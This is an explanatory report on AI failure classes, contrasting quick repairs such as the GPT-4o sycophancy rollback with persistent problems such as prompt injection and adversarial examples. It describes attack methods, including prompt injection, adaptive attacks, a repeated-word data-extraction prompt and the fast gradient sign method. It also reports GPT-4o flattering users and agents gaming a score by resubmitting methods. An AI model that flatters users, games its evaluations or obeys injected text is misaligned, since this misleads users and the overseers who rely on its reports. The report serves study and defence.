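# AI failure classes that remain unfixed years after discovery

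## What counts as a failure class and what counts as a fix

Developers have fixed some failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems within days of the first complaints. Researchers have worked on others for more than a decade, through several changes in how engineers build the systems, and still have no solution that the field accepts. This difference bears on a common expectation that AI will become reliable as developers deploy systems, observe their failures and fix them in later versions. Comparing the two groups first requires defining what counts as a single failure and what counts as a fix.

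OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a quick repair. On Friday 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

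An adversarial example is an input, often an image, to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gets it wrong. Two research groups described the effect in 2013. Thirteen years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still count resistance to such changes as largely unsolved in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, although they regard it as a toy version of the real security problem.

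### How a model learns and what it reads

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Training software feeds the model an example and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the wanted one. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss, and moves each parameter a little the other way. Repeated over enormous numbers of examples, these steps produce the behaviour. (An attacker can run the same calculation on the input instead of the parameters, which is how most adversarial images come about.)

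Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, go through several rounds of training. They first learn to predict text from a huge collection of it. They are then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller and more selective set of data. OpenAI says it uses supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or other models, then reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Repairing a model therefore differs from repairing ordinary software, because there is no faulty line to correct and a change meant to improve one behaviour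 can disturb another.

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of any web page or email that the system has opened all go into that sequence. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". A model can therefore obey text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer, which is called prompt injection.

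### Classes and instances

Software security has long used separate names for a type of flaw and for one occurrence of it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a community catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness. A CWE number identifies the type, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains, while a specific vulnerability in a product receives a CVE number once it is publicly known.

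The same division works for AI. A failure class is a set of failures that share a cause, and a failure instance is one concrete case, such as one input that triggers the failure. The division is harder to apply to AI because the cause of a model's behaviour is not written down anywhere, so researchers have to infer it and sometimes revise their explanation. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* describes one such revision. The company's security team had reported that repeated character sequences could make ChatGPT models disregard their guardrails, and later work suggested that the real trigger was repeated tokens. That connected the finding to a repeated-word attack that outside researchers published in November 2023, so two reports that had looked unrelated probably belonged to one class.

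### Patch, mitigation, containment and fix

That November attack also gives the clearest example of a patch, a change that stops known instances of a failure but leaves the class in place. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post accompanying a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that a simple repeated-word prompt made the chatbot emit several megabytes of its training data at a cost of about 200 dollars. In the strongest configuration, over five percent of the output was copied verbatim from the training data in stretches of at least 50 tokens. A filter for such prompts would stop this attack, but the model would still contain the memorized data, which other attacks could extract. The researchers therefore distinguish patching an exploit from fixing the underlying vulnerability. SecurityWeek reported that the attack stopped working after the researchers notified OpenAI.

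A mitigation makes a whole class of failures rarer or harder to trigger without ending it. Against prompt injection, developers train models to give priority to instructions from trusted parties, or mark outside text so that the model is less likely to act on it. Both methods help, but neither creates a real boundary between trusted instructions and outside text within the sequence of tokens.

Containment limits the harm from a failure without changing the model. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes how an injected prompt could make ChatGPT send private data to an outside server in a request for an image. OpenAI added a check on images before display, which made this kind of leak harder but left the model as vulnerable to prompt injection as before.

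A fix is a remedy after which testers who know the remedy cannot reproduce failures of that class at a rate that matters in use. The best model comes from outside AI, in the fix for SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written site runs them. Parameterised queries send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever the attacker types.

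### Attackers, tests and rates

Whether a fix works depends on the threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Under the usual threat model for images, an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels an altered image x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, D is a measure of distance and ε is a small limit. A typical limit lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

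Threat models for language have no such formula and are described in words instead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. The attacker controlled a set part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. To succeed, the attack had to produce that action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. Real attackers usually know less, so the organisers present their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

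An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use, and later results support them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences for language models. Most of these defences had reported attack success close to zero, but the new attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar jump on a single model. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest existing attack succeeded against an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, and the strongest attack built for that version succeeded in 81%.

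Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attacks that succeed. They mean little without the number of attempts allowed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula with p = 0.57 predicts near certainty. The average hides that some tasks succeed far more easily than others, so evaluators have to measure the rate over many attempts rather than calculate it from the average.

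The success rate also depends on the denominator. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants held 271,588 test chats, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and scored 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per chat, the measure the organisers use, or 12.8% per submission.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a remedy cuts a failure's rate from 5% to 0.2%. In ordinary use, at a million requests a day, failures drop from 50,000 to 2,000. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded before and now has about an 18% chance, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 86%. A rate of 0.2% might count as a fix for a chatbot that is occasionally too flattering, but it is only a mitigation where an attacker can easily make many attempts and a single success empties a mailbox. In the competition, successes also kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts for all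 13 models, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Even a measured rate of zero would not show that a failure is fixed. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

A failure can also disappear because the product around the model changed. After OpenAI had acted on the repeated-word attack, a journalist tried it again for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. GPT-3.5 repeated the word without leaking anything on OpenAI's own service, but a GPT-3.5 model on Microsoft's cloud still broke off into random text, though he could not verify that the text came from training data. One person's trial is thin evidence, but it is enough to keep classifying OpenAI's change as a patch. The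 same caution applies when a developer withdraws the feature that failed, or makes the model refuse so much that it is no longer useful, because a fix has to leave the system able to do its job.

A new name can also make an old failure class look recent. In January 2025, CAISI introduced the term "agent hijacking" for a type of indirect prompt injection, which is prompt injection that arrives through outside content. CAISI prefers this term and has since treated it as another name for indirect prompt injection. The cause is the same mixture of trusted and untrusted text, so the class keeps its original date of 2022.

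A failure class can also persist in practice because people don't adopt an existing remedy. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but few websites had protected themselves by about 2010, when attacks peaked, according to David C. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. A long record of failures in the field is therefore weak evidence that a problem is technically hard, unless we also know that people tried the best available remedy.

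### How wide a class is

These verdicts all depend on how broadly the failure class is defined. The excess flattery that one GPT-4o update introduced was over in days, but the broader problem of sycophancy was not. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI said that an older reward signal had held it in check, which implies that the tendency existed before the update and that restoring the previous version brought back the check without removing the tendency.

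Software security has no natural level of generality for defining a failure class. MITRE sorts weaknesses into four levels of abstraction: pillars, such as "Incorrect Calculation", then classes, bases, and variants tied to a particular language or technology. Nobody will ever fix incorrect calculation as a whole, but a programmer can fix one misuse of one function in an afternoon. People can therefore make AI failures look permanent or tractable by choosing how broadly to describe them.

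A workable rule is to define a failure class by the narrowest cause that still produces new failures after the known ones are blocked. For the repeated-word attack, that cause is memorization, since a filter on repetition leaves the memorized data in the model. For prompt injection, it is the missing boundary between instructions and data. People can still dispute how to define a class when its cause is uncertain, as it partly is for adversarial examples, which Rando and colleagues say the field has struggled to explain fully.

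### When a class counts as persistent

A failure class is persistent if it still lacks an accepted and deployed fix at least three years and several model generations after someone documented it, though it may still be fixed later. A model generation is the interval between one major release of a developer's model and the next. The three-year threshold is a convention. It gives developers time to train several new models knowing about the problem, and it includes prompt injection. A five-year threshold would exclude prompt injection until 2027 but still include adversarial examples.

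The dates also involve some choice. The date for adversarial examples is 2013, when sustained research began, although research on evading spam filters anticipated them as early as 2004. The date for backdoors (behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a secret trigger is present) is 2019, when the work that Rando and colleagues cite was published. Hallucinations (plausible false statements that a model presents as fact) and shortcuts (features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general) have no agreed first report, but both meet the threshold because they were familiar before 2023.

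| Failure class | First documented | Outcome as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | Mitigation |
| Backdoors | By 2019 | Mitigation |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Mitigation and containment |
| Extraction of memorized training data | Before 2023 | Patches for known attacks, some mitigation |
| Hallucination | Before 2023 | Mitigation |
| Shortcut learning | Before 2023 | Mitigation |
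| Excess flattery from the GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Fix for the narrow class; wider sycophancy remains |

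## Failures that were fixed within weeks or one model generation

The table lists five failures in OpenAI and Anthropic products that the companies addressed quickly or when they replaced a component in a later model. The cause is gone in some cases, but in others the same kind of failure survived the repair or came back in a new form.

| Failure | Start or discovery | Remedy | Time taken | What remained |
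|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Corrected routing, 4 September | 30 days | Cause removed |
| Stray foreign characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | Rollback, 2 September | 8 days | Cause removed |
| Claude's most probable next word dropped | Late August 2025 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then an exact calculation | About 10 to 18 days | Cause removed, after an older workaround had hidden it |
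| Excess flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Rollback, 28–29 April | 5 days | Sycophancy in general |
| Glitch tokens, which make models behave erratically | Mid-January 2023 | Apparent patch to ChatGPT by 14 February 2023; new tokenizer in May 2024 | 1 month; 16 months | New glitch tokens |

### Faults in the software around the model

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models, not to the models' parameters.

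One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in traffic distribution then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. Engineers reversed the change that caused this and added a test for unexpected characters.

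The third bug had a longer history. After a language model rates the possible next tokens, the surrounding software picks one of the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. The error occurred because steps of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens as most probable. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. But for eight months the workaround had also hidden a fault in a different operation, a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens that sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic replaced it with an exact search, which was slightly less efficient.

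Finding the bugs caused much of the delay. Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records mitigations for all the identified causes by 12 September and lists the incident as closed on 17 September. The postmortem appeared the same day, too early to show whether any of the bugs would return.

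### A rollback that left sycophancy in place

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model itself, but OpenAI could still reverse it quickly because it had kept the previous version. The company had missed the model's sycophancy before release, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had probably helped to cause it.

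OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Afterwards, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on their feedback. These measures target sycophancy as a class.

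The wider class of failure, sycophancy, was already known in 2023, when Sharma and colleagues published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used that benchmark and another to measure sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model that tended to give in to a user's stated belief. They had AI agents try 221 ways of retraining it, and the best closed only 26% of the gap between the model's original results and perfect ones. They chose this model because it had much room for improvement, so its results don't show how sycophantic the leading models of 2026 are. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also mitigated sycophancy with an automated agent.

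### Glitch tokens and new tokenizers

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described strings that OpenAI's models could not repeat. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to other strings with evasions and insults. Rumbelow and Watkins ran all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary through the older model, tested the suspicious ones on ChatGPT, and found 374 problematic tokens. About 133 produced strange behaviour, while most of the rest were fragments that ChatGPT completed into familiar words.

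Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens in mid-January, according to the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III*. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* gives 5 February as the publication date. By 14 February, they had noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although older models still had the problem. In June 2023, Willison collected examples of a later model, GPT-4, misreading "davidjl", probably the username of a prolific Reddit poster.

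These failures begin with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary before training the language model, usually by repeatedly joining neighbouring fragments that often occur together in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the text used to train the model, some tokens hardly ever appear in training. The model represents each token by a list of numbers that training adjusts, and for these rare tokens the numbers remain almost meaningless.

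Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found glitch tokens automatically. They looked for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of tokens known to be unused, or had stayed close to zero. They then asked the model to repeat each candidate, using prompts that work for ordinary tokens, and confirmed those whose probability stayed below 1%. Every model they tested had such tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

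A comparison of three models supports the explanation that glitch tokens appear when a tokenizer and its model are trained on different data. GPT-J used GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 200 of its 999 candidates were glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX had a vocabulary of the same size, but its developers built the tokenizer from the same data as the model, and only 10 of 993 candidates were glitch tokens. When OLMo's developers reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with other training data, the count rose to 178 of 993.

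A new tokenizer removes the old glitch tokens and can introduce others. Land and Bartolo found that all OpenAI models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from the vocabulary used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o's new, larger vocabulary contained new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Several strings that caused problems in Anthropic's Claude 2.1 caused none in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. But Land and Bartolo had no accurate tokenizer for Claude 3, so they could not search those models for new glitch tokens in the same way.

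Developers therefore fixed particular glitch tokens within one model generation, but glitch tokens as a class persisted. Methods for preventing them are known. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, before the expensive main one. GPT-NeoX shows that matching the tokenizer's data to the model's removes most of the problem. Existing models are harder to repair, and researchers were still working on them in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* proposed splitting glitch tokens differently without retraining the model.

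### Ten failures and an automated researcher

The most systematic evidence that developers can quickly reduce alignment failures, in which a model departs from what its developers and users want, comes from the study that measured sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one of ten failures at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents could not see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

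For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed 25% of its gap to 1.00. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

| Failure | Behaviour tested | Gap closed |
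|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model represents as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
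| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The gains largely carried over to tests that the agents had not optimised for. The researchers held back one benchmark for each of the ten failures, and models retrained with the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten. For power seeking and privacy, though, the held-out questions came from another part of a benchmark that the agents had used. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In tests with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and questions another over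 several turns, the retrained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight researchers, all with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure, spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck as well as iteration. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, the size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether one compares averages or best results. Anthropic reports in its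 summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

The retraining may also have made the models less useful. Their scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures, including prompt injection and hallucination. Each drop is within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell. The check meant to reject damaging methods could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

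These methods also mitigate failures without eliminating them. They closed 79% of the gap on prompt injection, and the held-out test for that failure was a 2024 benchmark, so it contained no adaptive attacks on the new training.

The agents sometimes cheated too. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, warns that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat brazenly and often miss the point of the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more broadly that when people cannot easily check the work, optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues therefore limit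 their claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

They also compared the released version of Claude Opus 4.8 with an early version that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The released version closed 72% of the early version's gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. Training data produced by Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. Measured failure rates can therefore fall a long way between versions of one model. The released model still fell short of a perfect score. The audit included sycophancy, but the combined score does not show how much of the shortfall was due to it.

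### What the quick repairs have in common

In the clearest cases, engineers could trace the failure to a recent change and return to a version that worked. Anthropic could undo a deployment, and OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, without losing much that users relied on. Developers had no earlier version without glitch tokens to return to, but the problem comes from the tokenizer, a separate component they can replace when they train a new model.

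These fixes also didn't have to withstand attackers. No one was trying to send Claude's requests to the wrong server, so a fix that worked on ordinary traffic was enough. Ordinary users could also see the failures, and their reactions helped expose the flattery in GPT-4o and the bugs in Claude after the developers' own tests had missed them.

The sample is not representative, since much of it comes from developers' own accounts, and companies have more reason to publish detailed histories of solved problems than of unsolved ones. It shows that quick repair is possible, but not how common it is. It also offers little guidance for failures such as prompt injection, which a developer cannot fix by restoring an earlier model because the earlier models have the same weakness.

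## How adversarial examples work and why they exist

Restoring an earlier model does not help against adversarial examples either. Researchers have studied their cause for more than a decade and proposed several explanations, each with some evidence, but they do not agree on which is right.

### The discovery

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, credits Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, with showing that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave the message readable. The filters were linear classifiers, which give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message and label the message spam if the total is high enough. Spammers could therefore disguise the words with the highest weights or add words typical of ordinary mail.

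Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which combine features in more complicated ways, would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the files past it, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used the gradient instead (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2013). They calculated how the detector's score changed with each feature of a file, altered the file slightly in the direction that lowered the score, and repeated this up to a maximum distance from the original. They only added keywords to files, and five to ten additions almost always defeated a linear detector. Nonlinear detectors failed too, although neural networks resisted until the attack also made the files' features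 more like those of harmless files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

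### The perturbation bound and the gradient sign method

Researchers have measured the size of the change in several ways. Biggio and colleagues limited the total change across all features, and Szegedy and colleagues minimised the Euclidean distance. The limit that later work most often uses applies to each pixel value separately:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, taken over all pixel values i

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual allowance of 8 steps out of 255 gives ε ≈ 0.031. This bound stands in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing, which nobody can write as a formula. Real attackers may not care whether their changes are nearly invisible. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial changes should be as small as possible, because an attacker would rather use the whole allowance to produce a confident error.

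Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to use that allowance in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead of the parameters. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

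With ε = 0.25, this made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That ε is large, but the digits are nearly black and white and stay easy to read. For a colour photograph, ε = 0.007 changed a much larger network's label.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success with a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its weight. Take a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has n = 3,072 values, and let the weights have an average size of m = 0.01. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by as much. Each change pushes the score the same way, so the total shift is

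ε · m · n = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the image started on the correct side of the boundary with a score of 0.5, it is now on the wrong side. Each pixel value contributed only a tiny part of that shift.

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. About half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, and they mostly cancel. What remains is a matter of chance, like the distance from the starting point after n steps forwards or backwards at random. The variances of independent steps add up, so the variance of the total is n times that of one step and its typical size is √n times one step. With weights of equal size, that gives

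ε · m · √n ≈ (8/255) × 0.01 × 55.4 ≈ 0.017

The aligned change is about 55 times as effective as the random one, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount. The ratio is n/√n = √n, so it grows with the size of the image. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 388.

Szegedy and colleagues measured the same contrast in a small neural network. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every digit in its training set, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. A model can therefore pass tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

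### Pockets or straight lines

The arithmetic proves that a linear classifier with many inputs can have adversarial examples. Researchers dispute whether it also explains those of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. Random testing would then almost never find one, even though one would lie near every image.

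Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a simpler explanation, that networks share the weakness of linear classifiers because engineers build them from largely linear parts, which are easier to train. When the researchers moved an image along the gradient sign direction, the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They also tested a type of network that is far from linear because it responds only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was just 1.2%.

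The linear explanation inspired the gradient sign method, which works, but a later test counts against the explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each. If linearity were the whole cause, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

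### Features that people cannot see

The linear explanation also leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these weights to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. They argue that many features are useful but not robust. Training for accuracy rewards any predictive pattern, whether an animal's ears or a faint texture that no person would notice.

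The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used training images that look mislabelled to a person. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat" in a new training set. A new network was trained on this set and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

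| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test because every altered dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer. The network must have learned from the alterations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

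Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by a model already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a considerably more robust network, so the weakness does not come from the training method alone. If the researchers are right, a developer who trains a new model for accuracy on ordinary data will reproduce the weakness each time, because the training rewards the behavior that causes it.

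The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples arise this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features, and that Goh found a small amount of visible, robust information leaking into the randomly labelled set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the non-robust features are really useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples that do not exploit these features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. If that division holds, adversarial examples are at least two failure classes with different causes, and fixing one might not fix the other.

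### Too little data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how many examples a learner needs in an artificial problem with two classes. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions, and the two clouds are centred on opposite sides of the origin. They set the noise so that one example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. A learner needs more examples to keep the error that low against an attacker with a fixed ε, and that number grows roughly with √d.

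A few noisy examples give only a weak estimate of where the class centres lie. The estimated difference between the classes is spread over many dimensions and is so small in each that the attacker can cancel it without exceeding ε. The altered examples then contain no information that distinguishes the classes. This holds for every learning algorithm until it gets more data.

Results on real images were similar. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against attacks correctly classified nearly all of its training images when they were attacked, but only 47% of attacked new images, compared with about 87% of unaltered new images. The type of data also matters. In images of digits that are nearly black and white, rounding each pixel to black or white removes a small perturbation, and building this step into the network sharply reduced the number of training examples it needed. The same step made no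 significant difference on CIFAR-10.

This result is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of training. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using non-robust features, since more data would only confirm that they are predictive. Training against attacks pushes the network to drop those features, but the network may then lack the data to learn good substitutes.

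### Features that share dimensions

Two papers from 2025 examine networks' internal representations. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. A network can represent more features than the space has dimensions by assigning them directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. These features interfere with each other. If two directions overlap by 10%, raising one feature by 1 raises the reading of the other by 0.1, and raising ten such features by 1 each raises it by 1.

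An attacker can use this interference between features to change a target feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), this would explain why the perturbations look like noise, and its results strongly imply that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. It also reports that correlations between inputs affect which features overlap.

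Ilyas and colleagues hold that a perturbation contains patterns that really do predict the new label, whereas the superposition account attributes the error to interference, which requires only features that happen to overlap with the target. In the experiment with mislabelled images, a second network learned from the first one's perturbations. This is hard to explain if the overlaps are accidents of one network, but easier if correlations in the data produce similar overlaps in both. Comparing three models was enough to support a single cause for glitch tokens, but no proposed cause accounts for all adversarial examples, although each has been shown to be enough in some setting.

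### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks, two on one half and one on the other. They then altered separate test images to fool the first network and gave the altered images to all three. The table shows the share of these images that each network misclassified and the average change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

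| Change to the images | Network attacked | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
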